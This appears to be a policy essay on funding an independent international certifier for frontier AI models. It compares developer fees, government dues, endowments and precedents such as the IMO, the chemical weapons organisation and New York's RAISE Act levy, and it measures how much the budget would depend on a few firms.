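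If companies fund the tools, a developer that helps to build a test may still learn how to pass it, which is the risk Hassabis wants secret tests to avoid. Tabassi warned that developers can also run a published test privately and submit a model only when they know it will pass. Companies could perhaps pay for the computers and general software while evaluators wrote the test questions and kept them secret. That would require a stricter separation between tools and tests than the article makes.

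### Who pays the evaluators

The plan is least clear about evaluation, the job that matters most to a company awaiting a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, could work with a civil rights group like the Center for Democracy & Technology to coordinate existing evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities. The article doesn't say who would pay the evaluators.

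Two later passages suggest that companies would provide funding. One recommends that any agreement pair multiyear financial commitments from developers with access to their models, including models they use only in-house, so that neither can "be quietly withdrawn". The other, near the end, reads: "Industry can fund and staff most of what is missing." Evaluators are the ones who need access to models, so tying the money to access suggests that some of it would reach them, although the commitments could be read as covering only the shared tools.

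If that reading is right, the plan keeps companies from defining safety but lets them help pay the people who apply the definition. A multiyear commitment would protect those people only for a while. Under a five-year agreement, an evaluator could refuse a model in the first year without much fear for its income, but a refusal in the fifth year would come during renewal talks. If each company also chose its own evaluator, the arrangement would start to resemble the credit-rating model that the article warns against. Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund would take that choice away from the companies.

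A ban on industry money would not by itself make an evaluator independent, because companies now grant access to their models at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that takes no industry money can still test only what a developer agrees to show it, and the threat of losing access may be as effective as the threat of losing funding. A total ban would therefore need a law guaranteeing access alongside it.

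### Taxes, gifts and endowments

Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source of neutral money. The obvious candidates are taxes, philanthropy and an endowment.

Taxes could easily cover the cost. If the 26 countries that had signed the September statement equally shared an annual budget of $50–500 million, each would owe about $2–19 million a year. Some of that money would still come from developers, since they pay taxes too. But a company can't reduce its tax bill because it dislikes a verdict, and for this purpose that matters more than where the money came from.

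Public money has practical drawbacks. It often comes with government pay scales, and *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article, counts freedom from those scales as an advantage of industry funding. Governments can also miss payments without hostile intent. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between funding its domestic research institutes and paying its fees to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Curl reports that CERN suspended the fees so that Greece could stay a member. A certifier would need savings to cover a member's missed payments in the same way.

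**Philanthropy** would be quicker to arrange and could pay market salaries. But a foundation can change its priorities, and a donor whose fortune consists of AI shares is hardly neutral. Curl cites rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed for voluntary gifts to international bodies: a minimum number of donors, a cap on each donor's share of a programme, and a list of the conditions donors may attach. With a cap of 10%, a certifier with an annual budget of $50 million would need at least ten donors, each giving up to $5 million a year. If the budget were $500 million, ten donors would each have to give $50 million a year. Curl thinks voluntary money suits side projects such as one-off reports better, because a donor's departure would do less damage there.

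An endowment would come closest to real independence. The certifier would invest a large sum and live on the returns, so nobody could punish a refusal to certify by stopping the next year's payment. The nearest example in Curl's article is the US Federal Reserve, which funds itself from interest on the assets it owns. The comparison is weak, because a central bank can create the money it uses to buy those assets, while a certifier would have to get its capital from someone else.

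The certifier would need a large endowment. If it could safely spend 4% of the endowment each year, a normal but cautious assumption, a $50 million budget would require $1.25 billion and a $500 million budget $12.5 billion. Few foundations would put that much into an untested organisation. Developers could most easily afford it, which is awkward for supporters of a ban, because an irrevocable gift from developers would be industry money yet would give them less hold over later verdicts than a yearly grant from a friendly foundation. Developers could still demand influence at the founding, and if costs grew faster than the investments, the certifier would have to ask them for more. It would also have to avoid owning shares in AI companies, because refusing certification might reduce the value of its own investments.

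An endowment looks much more manageable if it funds only the specifications. The hypothetical $10 million budget would require an endowment of $250 million, which a group of governments and foundations could plausibly raise.

### Pressure from governments

Defenders of industry funding reply that public funders also gain influence over the bodies they support. Their best example is the World Health Organization, which depends on voluntary donors. Curl notes the criticism that it cares more about pleasing donors than protecting health. The suspicion that it held back on the coronavirus to keep China's money resembles the worry about developers, since China wouldn't have had to threaten anyone if officials could guess that they might lose the money.

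An AI certifier could be in a harder position. Curl expects any decision that appears to shift power between the United States and China to upset one of them. But the example is evidence against relying on money that donors, whether governments or companies, can withdraw at will. It is weaker evidence against fixed dues, although governments sometimes refuse to pay those too.

The US government's AI testing centre shows that political pressure doesn't require an outside donor. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials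 at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). These reports don't show that anyone changed a test result, but it is harder for outsiders to find out whether anyone did when the centre doesn't publish its research.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that AI needs independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The Lawfare article defends self-regulation more broadly. It argues that every scheme risks capture, including the present one, in which technology companies influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a self-regulatory organisation would at least bring that influence into a formal public process.

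That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks public funding guarantees independence, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. Companies with a formal role could also still lobby in private. The pressures differ too. Developers that pay for certification mostly want their own models approved. Governments may want their own companies' models approved and their rivals' refused, so if many governments paid, some of the pressure might cancel out.

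Governments' influence over the certifier would cancel out only if no government paid too large a share. Even with a cap of 20%, a government that paid the maximum and then stopped would cut the certifier's income by a fifth, twice as much as any one of ten equal developers could.

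## The case for billing governments, which then bill developers

Developers could bear the cost of a certifier without paying it directly. The certifier would send each member government a yearly bill proportional to the size of its country's AI industry, and each government would recover the money at home however it liked. This would be an assessed contribution with an unusual formula, since most international bodies base contributions on national income.

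Suppose the certifier needs $100 million a year and one country has 30% of the world's frontier AI, by a measure the members have agreed on. Its government owes $30 million. The government could charge its five frontier developers $6 million each, charge the largest one more, or use general taxes. The certifier gets $30 million in every case. If the certifier refuses to approve a model, the developer can't retaliate by cancelling a payment, because it owes any fee to its own government.

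Governments are also better at collecting money because they have tax offices and courts, while an international body can do little to a company that ignores an invoice. If a developer goes bankrupt, its government still owes the full bill. Each country can decide whether to spare its start-ups the fee, so members don't have to agree on that internationally. Curl likes formulas of this kind because the members that gain most from an organisation also pay most towards it.

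### Ships, satellites and chemical weapons

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes safety and pollution rules for shipping, charges governments largely by the tonnage of the ships on their registers. *A/1.04 (NV.47)*, a budget document, lists $9,341,300 that members had to cover for 1980, of which basic charges raised $255,000. Dividing the remaining $9,086,300 by the 406.6 million tons on all members' registers gave a rate of about $22.35 per thousand tons. A country with 50 million tons would have owed about $1.1 million on top of its basic charge.

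The present formula also depends partly on a country's ability to pay. Marine Link's *IMO Assembly Adopts New Capacity Development Strategy* (2025) reports that member states owe £38.1 million of the £43.4 million budget for 2026. Liberia's share for 2025 was £5.5 million, nearly 15% of the £37.5 million total, according to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*.

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run some of the world's largest ship registers and charge foreign owners for flying their flags. Together the three paid nearly 40% of the IMO's budget from 2013 to 2016, according to InfluenceMap's *IMO Shipping Report* (2018), although they produced less than 0.1% of the world's economic output. Shipowners in effect fund much of the IMO through the registers, without the IMO having to bill them.

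Advanced chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to tonnage. To use invented numbers, if members had 20 million chips and the certifier needed $90 million after basic charges, the rate would be $4.50 a chip, and a country with 10 million chips would owe $45 million. The certifier would need a reliable count of each country's chips.

Billing governments by the chip would also require a rule for assigning each chip to a country. Shipowners can register their ships where fees are low, and an American developer can rent a data centre in the Gulf. If the country hosting the chips were charged, a Gulf government would receive the bill for those chips and could pass it on to the data centre's owner. Charging the country where the developer has its headquarters would tie the bill more closely to the developer, but companies can move their headquarters too. No company would move chips or headquarters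 to avoid a fee of $4.50 a chip, since an advanced chip costs thousands of dollars. A much higher rate, or strict reviews that came with membership, might give companies a reason to move.

The IMO is a stronger precedent for collecting fees through governments than for keeping a certifier independent. It mostly writes rules, and national authorities certify the ships, so a shipowner who fails an inspection has little reason to attack the IMO's funding.

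The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) charges for specific pieces of work. A company that wants to operate satellites needs radio frequencies that won't interfere with other countries' systems, and it must apply through its national regulator, which submits the filing to the ITU. ITU staff then examine the filing and charge a fee based on its type and complexity. The government can have the ITU invoice the operator directly, or pay the fee and recover the money from the operator. If nobody pays, the ITU can cancel the filing.

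An AI certifier could copy this by accepting models only from governments and charging them for each review. A country whose developers submitted 30 models would pay more than one whose developers submitted two, which is fair if the reviews cost about the same. But the certifier's income would depend on how many models arrived, as with any submission fee, and a government could hold back a model it didn't want foreigners to examine.

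The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to an AI certifier in one respect, because its inspectors visit particular sites and may report that a government has broken the rules. The treaty made countries that declared chemical weapons pay for destroying them and, in general, for verifying the destruction, while all members shared the ordinary budget. Countries that had never owned such weapons therefore avoided most of the cost of verifying that others had destroyed theirs. Under the same principle, countries with frontier AI developers would pay for examining the models, and every member would help pay for standards and administration.

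The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons paid its inspectors first and invoiced governments afterwards, and the payments often came late. In the early 2000s, slow reimbursement contributed to a cash shortage, and the organisation had to cut back on inspections. An AI certifier could ask for a deposit before each year's work and settle the difference later. That would protect it from slow payers, but if a government refused to pay the deposit, the certifier would have to examine that country's models for free or not examine them at all.

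### Certifying countries instead of companies

If governments pay, the certifier could also examine governments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Two of them worked at Microsoft, and most of the others at universities and research centres.

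Member states would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, and the organisation would check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would deal with the developers. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The models for this are the IMO, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and checks whether countries follow them.

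Trager and colleagues think this would ease the worries of countries with leading developers, because domestic regulators would handle the companies' secrets. It could also work quickly, since a regulator that found a violation wouldn't have to wait for an international body to act.

Under this plan, governments are the natural payers because they request the certificates. National regulators would do the expensive testing and could charge their developers for it, so the international body would need less money. Suppose it reviewed 26 countries every two years, or 13 a year, and each review took ten people three months. At $400,000 per person per year, the labour would cost $13 million, compared with $30 million for examining 30 models with teams of the same size. Only the international body would save this money, because national regulators would still have to examine the 30 models, and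 several may end up testing the same one.

Some countries would have no regulator able to do that. Trager and colleagues suggest the organisation could offer to monitor firms directly for states that want it to, which would let developing countries take part at low cost. If those countries paid less than the work costs, countries with larger AI industries would probably have to subsidise it.

An international body that certified countries rather than individual models would be more independent of developers, but it might find it harder to refuse certification. Rejecting one model annoys one developer and its government, whereas refusing to certify the United States would affect every American developer and offend the member with perhaps the largest bill. The body might therefore certify weak national systems and only ask for improvements. A national regulator funded by its own developers'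 fees could also face the pressures that international billing was supposed to remove, and the international body would have to be willing to criticise it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its International AI Agency would also monitor and harmonise national regulatory systems, but it would go on to trial audits and inspections of data centres. It would therefore deal more directly with developers than the organisation Trager and colleagues describe, and need more specialists. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, activities that Curl's comparison suggests can cost far more than enforcing standards.

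The agency's power would come mainly from the supply of advanced chips, which only countries with a certified system of regulation could import. Belfield would begin that scheme by giving each chip a unique identity and recording it in a registry, so the count needed for a chip-based bill would already exist. Trager and colleagues also want states to explore a registry of who owns specialised AI hardware.

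A ban on imported chips is a serious threat to most countries, but a weaker one to a country that controls the supply. In 2024, Belfield noted that many steps in the chip supply chain relied on only one to three companies. American firms design many of the most advanced chips, and it is hard to imagine an agency cutting the United States off from them over a failed review, let alone an unpaid bill.

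### Collecting the money in New York

New York has already passed a law that makes large developers pay for their own oversight. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

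Section 1428 of the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If it doesn't pay on time, the state can hold a hearing and levy an amount equal to what it owes. Failing to file, or to correct false information, carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

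Large developers have to pay, but the statute doesn't say how much or what their shares depend on. The basis for the shares could greatly change what each developer pays. Suppose the oversight office costs $10 million a year and five developers qualify, one with revenue of $400 billion and four with $25 billion each. With equal shares, every developer pays $2 million. With shares based on revenue, the largest pays $8 million and the others pay $500,000 each. Shares based on the number of models or on computing power would give different results again.

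New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the 1 January deadline and the maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but no rate for the charge. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee the developers. It got its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general also announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

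The department has charged other industries for supervision, which may show how it will charge AI developers. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* describes the department's proposal to charge cryptocurrency firms four quarterly assessments and a final one, all scaled to company size. Banks and insurers already paid for their supervision. A similar formula for AI would give the office money during the year, so it would not have to wait for funds as the chemical weapons inspectors did.

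The RAISE charge is closer to an annual levy than to an approval fee. The law mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and describe their models. DIGIT doesn't have to approve a model before release, so there is no evidence yet from New York on whether developers' money affects verdicts. Some of the more technical work will also be funded separately, through a new research centre at Binghamton University that has $55 million in donations and capital funding. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the developers' frameworks.

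The RAISE charge covers only the cost of New York's own law, and the federal government, not New York, would owe any assessed contribution to an international certifier. Congress could create a similar national levy, but if the money went into the general budget, Congress would still have to vote each year to send it to the certifier. Developers might then pay in full while the certifier received nothing. A law could instead direct the levy to the certifier automatically, so that stopping the payments would require another law.

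### When governments don't pay

The United States has a poor record of paying its dues. At the end of 2025 it owed the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) $90.3 million and €58.3 million, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025). About three quarters of the debt was for 2025 and the rest was from earlier years. The United States had the largest share of the FAO's assessed budget, 22%. China had the second-largest, 15%, and owed nothing.

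The CTBTO, which prepares to verify the ban on nuclear tests, is a closer comparison because it too must be ready to report things that powerful governments would rather deny. Its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that the United States had paid only part of its 2025 assessment by the end of that year. The CTBTO's list for 9 August 2026 shows that 95 states had paid that year's assessment in full. The United States was not among them, and China had paid only part. The August list is weaker evidence because governments could still pay before the year ended.

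The United States also leaves organisations altogether. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026, the same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The country rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

The 66 did not include the IMO or the ITU. One possible reason is that American companies need both. Their ships have to enter foreign ports, and their satellites need frequencies that other countries respect. The United States might find it similarly hard to leave a certifier whose approval opened foreign markets to American AI, but it could easily leave one that only published critical reports.

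The usual penalties for unpaid dues don't deter large countries much, because a government with money and good lawyers can pay just enough to avoid them. Members that fall too far behind at the IMO can lose their votes under Article 61 of its convention. *Africa's IMO IOUs could impact Council elections*, a Maritime Review article about African members that had lost their votes, lists São Tomé and Príncipe with a debt of £163,605. Lloyd's List reports that Russia kept its vote in 2025 by clearing what it owed from before 2024 and paying part of that year's bill.

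Curl suggests that an AI organisation could suspend other benefits, such as access to computing power, scientific reports or model evaluations. But refusing to evaluate models from a country that hasn't paid would make everyone else less safe. Withdrawing the country's certificate would be a much stronger threat, but other governments would then have to block American AI products because of an unpaid bill, and certificates would depend on payment as well as good oversight.

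Billing by the size of the AI industry also concentrates the risk. Suppose the United States had 60% of the fee base, China 25% and 25 other members 15% between them. The members could limit the damage from one defaulter by capping each share at 22%, the current American rate at the FAO. For a budget of $100 million, the bills would change like this:

| Member | Without a cap | With a 22% cap |
|---|---|---|
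| United States | $60 million | $22 million |
| China | $25 million | $22 million |
| 25 other members, total | $15 million | $56 million |
| Average for each of the 25 | $0.6 million | $2.2 million |

These shares are invented, and they assume that both large countries join. Without a cap, the certifier would need $120 million in reserve to survive two years of American non-payment. With a cap, it would need only $44 million, but countries with few or no frontier developers would pay more than half of the budget. Most of them couldn't recover that money from developers at home, so their taxpayers would pay, and the main argument for billing countries by the size of their AI industry would no longer hold.

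Developers would still have some influence. A company that disliked a verdict could ask its government to withhold the dues, and the lobbying over a possible American regulator in 2026 shows that some chief executives can get the president on the phone. Persuading a government is harder than stopping a payment, especially for a small developer, but the certifier would lose far more money if it worked. In the example without a cap, one company with access to the president could put $60 million at risk, while ten equal developers that paid the certifier directly could each withhold only $10 million. The home levy should therefore continue even when the government withholds the dues, so that the company at least saves no money by asking.

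Governments could also help collect the money without holding it. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, work this way. Member states report how much oil each company received, and companies that received more than 150,000 tonnes in a calendar year pay the levy (IOPC Funds, 2025). In November 2025 the governing bodies decided on levies totalling £34.5 million, according to *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. One of the funds also sets a minimum of one million tonnes for each member state, and if a country's companies received less, its government pays for the difference.

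An AI version of the oil funds could have governments report each developer's computing power and use national law to make the developers pay. Because the money would go directly to the certifier, finance ministries couldn't withhold it, although a government could still refuse to report its companies or stop enforcing the levy. The oil funds can spread their charges across many oil companies, while an AI certifier would bill perhaps ten developers.

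## How far the budget would depend on a few firms

The figure of ten developers is only a convenient guess. The number of firms a certifier could bill depends on how it defines a frontier developer. Under some definitions already in law, it could bill between five and eight.

### Who would have to pay

Laws often define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, because a developer can estimate that number before anyone tests the model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". By June 2025, *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, listed more than 30 publicly announced models above that threshold.

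California's law, like New York's, sets the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above that line. It forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast is rough, with 10 models by the start of 2027 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

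The number of models could grow without adding payers, since one company can train many of them. Epoch AI also projected how many new models a year would use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run. For 2030, its middle estimate is 11 and its cautious estimate is three, because in that case only one or two developers would keep paying for the biggest runs. A certifier that never raised its threshold would gradually take in models well behind the frontier, while one that raised it in step with the largest runs might have very few developers left to charge.

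Adding a revenue test cuts the list further. Like New York, California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That count is probably rough, because Brookings also describes the computing threshold as far above any current model, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. A better count should be available in 2027, because New York's bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the state to publish a list of registered large developers.

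New York counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a high-revenue corporate group could qualify as a large developer. An independent start-up with no sales would not qualify, even if it had billions from investors and the world's most capable model.

Hassabis would use tests of ability instead. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. On that evidence, Z.ai might start paying around the middle of 2027 if a certifier fixed its threshold at the frontier of late 2026, but might never reach a threshold that kept rising with the frontier.

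| Rule for deciding who pays | Best available count |
|---|---|
| Has the resources to build a foundation model | About 45 firms in 2024, by Curl's figure |
| Has trained a model above 10²⁵ operations | Over 30 models by June 2025, from fewer firms |
| Has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | About 30 models by the start of 2027 (forecast), from fewer firms |
| Has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and has over $500 million in revenue | 5–8 firms |

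A certifier could charge more firms by lowering the threshold, but this wouldn't make it much more independent. The extra firms would be smaller, and would pay little if the charge were based on their size. The certifier would also have to examine their models, or charge them for examinations that nobody thinks their models need.

### Cloud companies and developers

Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% charge on capital spending would fall mainly on the companies that build data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the four biggest American investors' spending plans for 2026, as of October. The table applies the 0.05% rate to the top of each company's range.

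| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Charge at 0.05% | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million | 29.7% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $205 billion | $102.5 million | 27.7% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million | 23.0% |
| Meta | $145 billion | $72.5 million | 19.6% |
| **Total** | **$740 billion** | **$370 million** | **100%** |

If each company were at the bottom of its range, the total would be $720 billion and the charge $360 million. Either charge would cover most of the budgets in Curl's $50–500 million range. But all the money would come from four companies, and losing any one of them would cut the certifier's income by between a fifth and nearly a third.

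The calculation overstates the fees, because it charges all capital spending, while Koivula and Tlaie meant to charge only the part for general-purpose AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion for its cloud business. If the charge covered only the cloud business, and the proportion held all year, Amazon would owe about $71 million instead of $110 million. Even that amount would include charges on computing unrelated to AI.

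The certifier's income would also change for reasons unrelated to its work. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, which would raise the charge to $500 million whether or not they trained more models. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. That cut would have cost the certifier $2.5 million.

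Companies can also move spending off their own books. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings. A charge would come to $20.5 million on the full cost but only $4.1 million on Meta's share. Fitzgerald isn't sure that even this share will appear in Meta's reported capital spending.

More seriously, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay almost nothing directly because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The four also include no Chinese company. ByteDance, which Epoch AI has listed among the developers with enough hardware for large-scale training, could join the base, but a Chinese developer that rents its chips would pay almost nothing directly, like OpenAI.

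Amazon could pass the charge on to Anthropic through higher rents, but Amazon could still refuse to pay it. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, so a cloud company may want a tenant's model approved almost as much as the tenant does.

New York's law does not count companies that only host other developers' models, or build products on them, as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same exclusion seems right for a certifier. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a charge on everyone who owns AI chips would fall largely on businesses with no frontier model to examine.

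A certifier could instead charge developers for the computing power they use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025 give five developers a total of about 6.1 million chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 28% of this total, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta's AI laboratory 16% and SpaceX's 10%. Charging $33 per H100 equivalent would raise about $200 million.

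Outsiders can't measure a developer's chip count well enough to bill for it. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million chips, mainly because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its hardware between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. At $33 a chip, DeepMind could owe between $33 million and $84 million. The certifier would need access to Google's internal records, or help from a government that could demand them.

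Spending on computing is easier to audit when a company rents its hardware, because there are invoices. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year. A 0.05% charge on that would be about $20 million. OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $50 billion over 2026, so its charge would be about $25 million. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If both grew at those rates for another year, Anthropic would owe more than OpenAI, so the certifier's largest payer could change from one budget to the next.

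The other obvious base for the fee is revenue. A revenue-based fee would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers wherever their chips came from, and regulators already use revenue to set maximum fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

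But somebody has to decide which revenue counts. Suppose two developers each earn $40 billion a year from AI, and one belongs to a larger group with $400 billion in total sales. If the certifier charges a percentage of group revenue, the one in the larger group pays ten times as much as its rival for much the same work. If it charges only for AI revenue, the group's accountants have to decide how much of the income from a search engine or a social network comes from AI, and they have an incentive to report a low figure. Meta would probably pay little under an AI-only charge, even though it is among the five large users of computing power in Epoch AI's estimates. In October it described its Muse models as expensive to run and expected them to become profitable only once their revenue was "at scale".

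I expect most designs would charge developers fees based on their revenue or computing costs. Either way, the basic difficulty would remain, because a handful of firms would still provide nearly all the money.

### A certifier with six payers

A hypothetical certifier needs $200 million a year and charges six firms, four American and two Chinese. The Chinese firms together pay a quarter of the total, which is about China's share of the large-scale models in Epoch AI's database, though share of models is a poor guide to share of revenue. If one firm leaves, the certifier raises the other firms' fees by the same percentage to keep its budget at $200 million.

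| Payer | Share | Yearly charge | Charge if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (American) | 30% | $60 million | – |
| B (American) | 25% | $50 million | $71.4 million |
| C (American) | 10% | $20 million | $28.6 million |
| D (American) | 10% | $20 million | $28.6 million |
| E (Chinese) | 15% | $30 million | $42.9 million |
| F (Chinese) | 10% | $20 million | $28.6 million |

If A leaves, the certifier loses $60 million in fees and has $140 million left. To replace the lost $60 million, each of the other five firms has to pay about 43% more. B's bill alone rises by $21.4 million.

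B might then leave too. If it did, the remaining four firms' original charges would bring in only $90 million, and they would have to pay more than twice as much as they did at the start. The certifier could instead cut its spending or use any savings, but a 30% cut would probably mean losing examiners who could find better-paid work at A.

Economists measure this sort of dependence with a concentration index, which they usually apply to the sellers in a market. Take each payer's share as a decimal, multiply it by itself and add up the results:

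0.30² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.10²
= 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.01
= 0.205

Squaring the shares gives large payers more weight, so A, which pays three times as much as C, adds nine times as much to the index. With a single payer the index would be 1, and with ten equal payers it would be 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal payers that would produce the same index. Here that number is about 4.9, so the certifier, with six payers, is roughly as exposed as it would be with five equal ones.

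The American competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 0.18 (1,800 on the scale they use). They had competition between sellers in mind, so the line is only a loose guide here. The invented certifier is above it, and so are both of the groups of real companies for which there are figures:

| Payers | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, charged on 2026 capital spending | 30% | 0.256 |
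| Five developers, charged on computing power used in December 2025 | 28% | 0.222 |
| Six invented payers | 30% | 0.205 |
| Ten equal payers | 10% | 0.100 |
| 3,000 equal payers | 0.03% | 0.0003 |

The index probably understates the risk because it ignores ties between payers. If A owned a large part of C, they might well act together, and the certifier could lose 40% of its income in one dispute. Real developers have similar ties. Google, itself a payer, is an investor in Anthropic, and SpaceX rents computing capacity to both.

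### Bodies with many payers and few

FINRA's 3,000 or so brokerages don't pay equal amounts, so its true index is higher than the one in the table's last row. It can still discipline a typical member without considering the effect on its own budget. The World Intellectual Property Organization is in a similar position because it has very many applicants, but we can't learn much from either about a body with six payers.

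Intergovernmental bodies offer a closer comparison for dependence on a few large payers. The United States owed 22% of UNESCO's regular budget when it stopped paying in 2011. UNESCO cut jobs and programmes but survived, so an organisation can survive losing a very large payer. However, UNESCO had nearly 200 other members and, unlike an AI certifier, did not decide whether American products could be sold.

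The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has only about 20 contractors, whose fees cover part of its costs. In 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold some of those contracts, applied for permission to mine to the United States, which isn't a member of the Authority. If the Authority lost contractors' fees, it could still draw on its member states' dues, but a certifier funded only by developers would have no other income.

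### When developers need the certifier too

The table of departures assumes that A can leave. Defenders of developer fees can reply that a company cannot realistically leave if it needs approval to sell its product, and that the certifier has more power over A than A has over it.

This reply is strong in some circumstances. Suppose A earns $20 billion a year in countries that require the certificate. Leaving would save it $60 million but put those sales, worth more than 300 times as much, at risk. A threat to leave over a fee, or even over one refused model, would not be credible. If a model were refused, A would do better to fix it and submit it again.

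This works only if approval is compulsory in markets that developers would not give up. The EU is the best current example of a large market's power, although its law doesn't require a certificate from an international body. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation and order a provider to reduce its risks. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 25 times A's yearly charge of $60 million. A small country acting alone has much less power. If A made only $50 million a year in profit in the countries that required the certificate, it would be better off leaving them than paying the charge.

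Even the government of a large market might waive the rule. If hospitals, banks and ministries relied on A's models, a lapsed certificate would hurt them as well as A, and A could ask for an exemption during the dispute. An exemption would immediately remove most of A's need for the certifier, while the certifier would still need A's $60 million.

The reply fails for voluntary schemes. Reports so far suggest that no law would require Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to stay in the Standards Authority they are planning. If the three shared its costs equally, each would provide a third, and the index would be 0.333. If one left, the other two companies' bills would rise by half. The company that left would face some embarrassment and might get awkward questions from customers, but it could keep selling its products.

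Mergers also weaken the reply. If A and B combined, the new company would pay 55% of the invented certifier's budget, and the index would rise from 0.205 to 0.355. The company would still need the certifier's approval, so in principle the two would still depend on each other, but governments would find it much harder to enforce a refusal against the supplier of most of the frontier AI in their countries. Such a merger is plausible, since SpaceX has already absorbed xAI, and Epoch AI's cautious scenario has only one or two companies still paying for the largest training runs.

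Internal use may be the biggest gap. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research, or for trading on its own account, could become richer and more capable while having less need for a certificate that only permits sales. New York's law partly addresses this. It covers developing and operating a frontier model as well as deploying one, and it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a company can avoid the law by training and running an internal model in another state. An international certifier would need similar rules in every country with enough computing power to host such a model, because otherwise the developer could move it to a country without them.

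## Whether paid certifiers give more lenient verdicts

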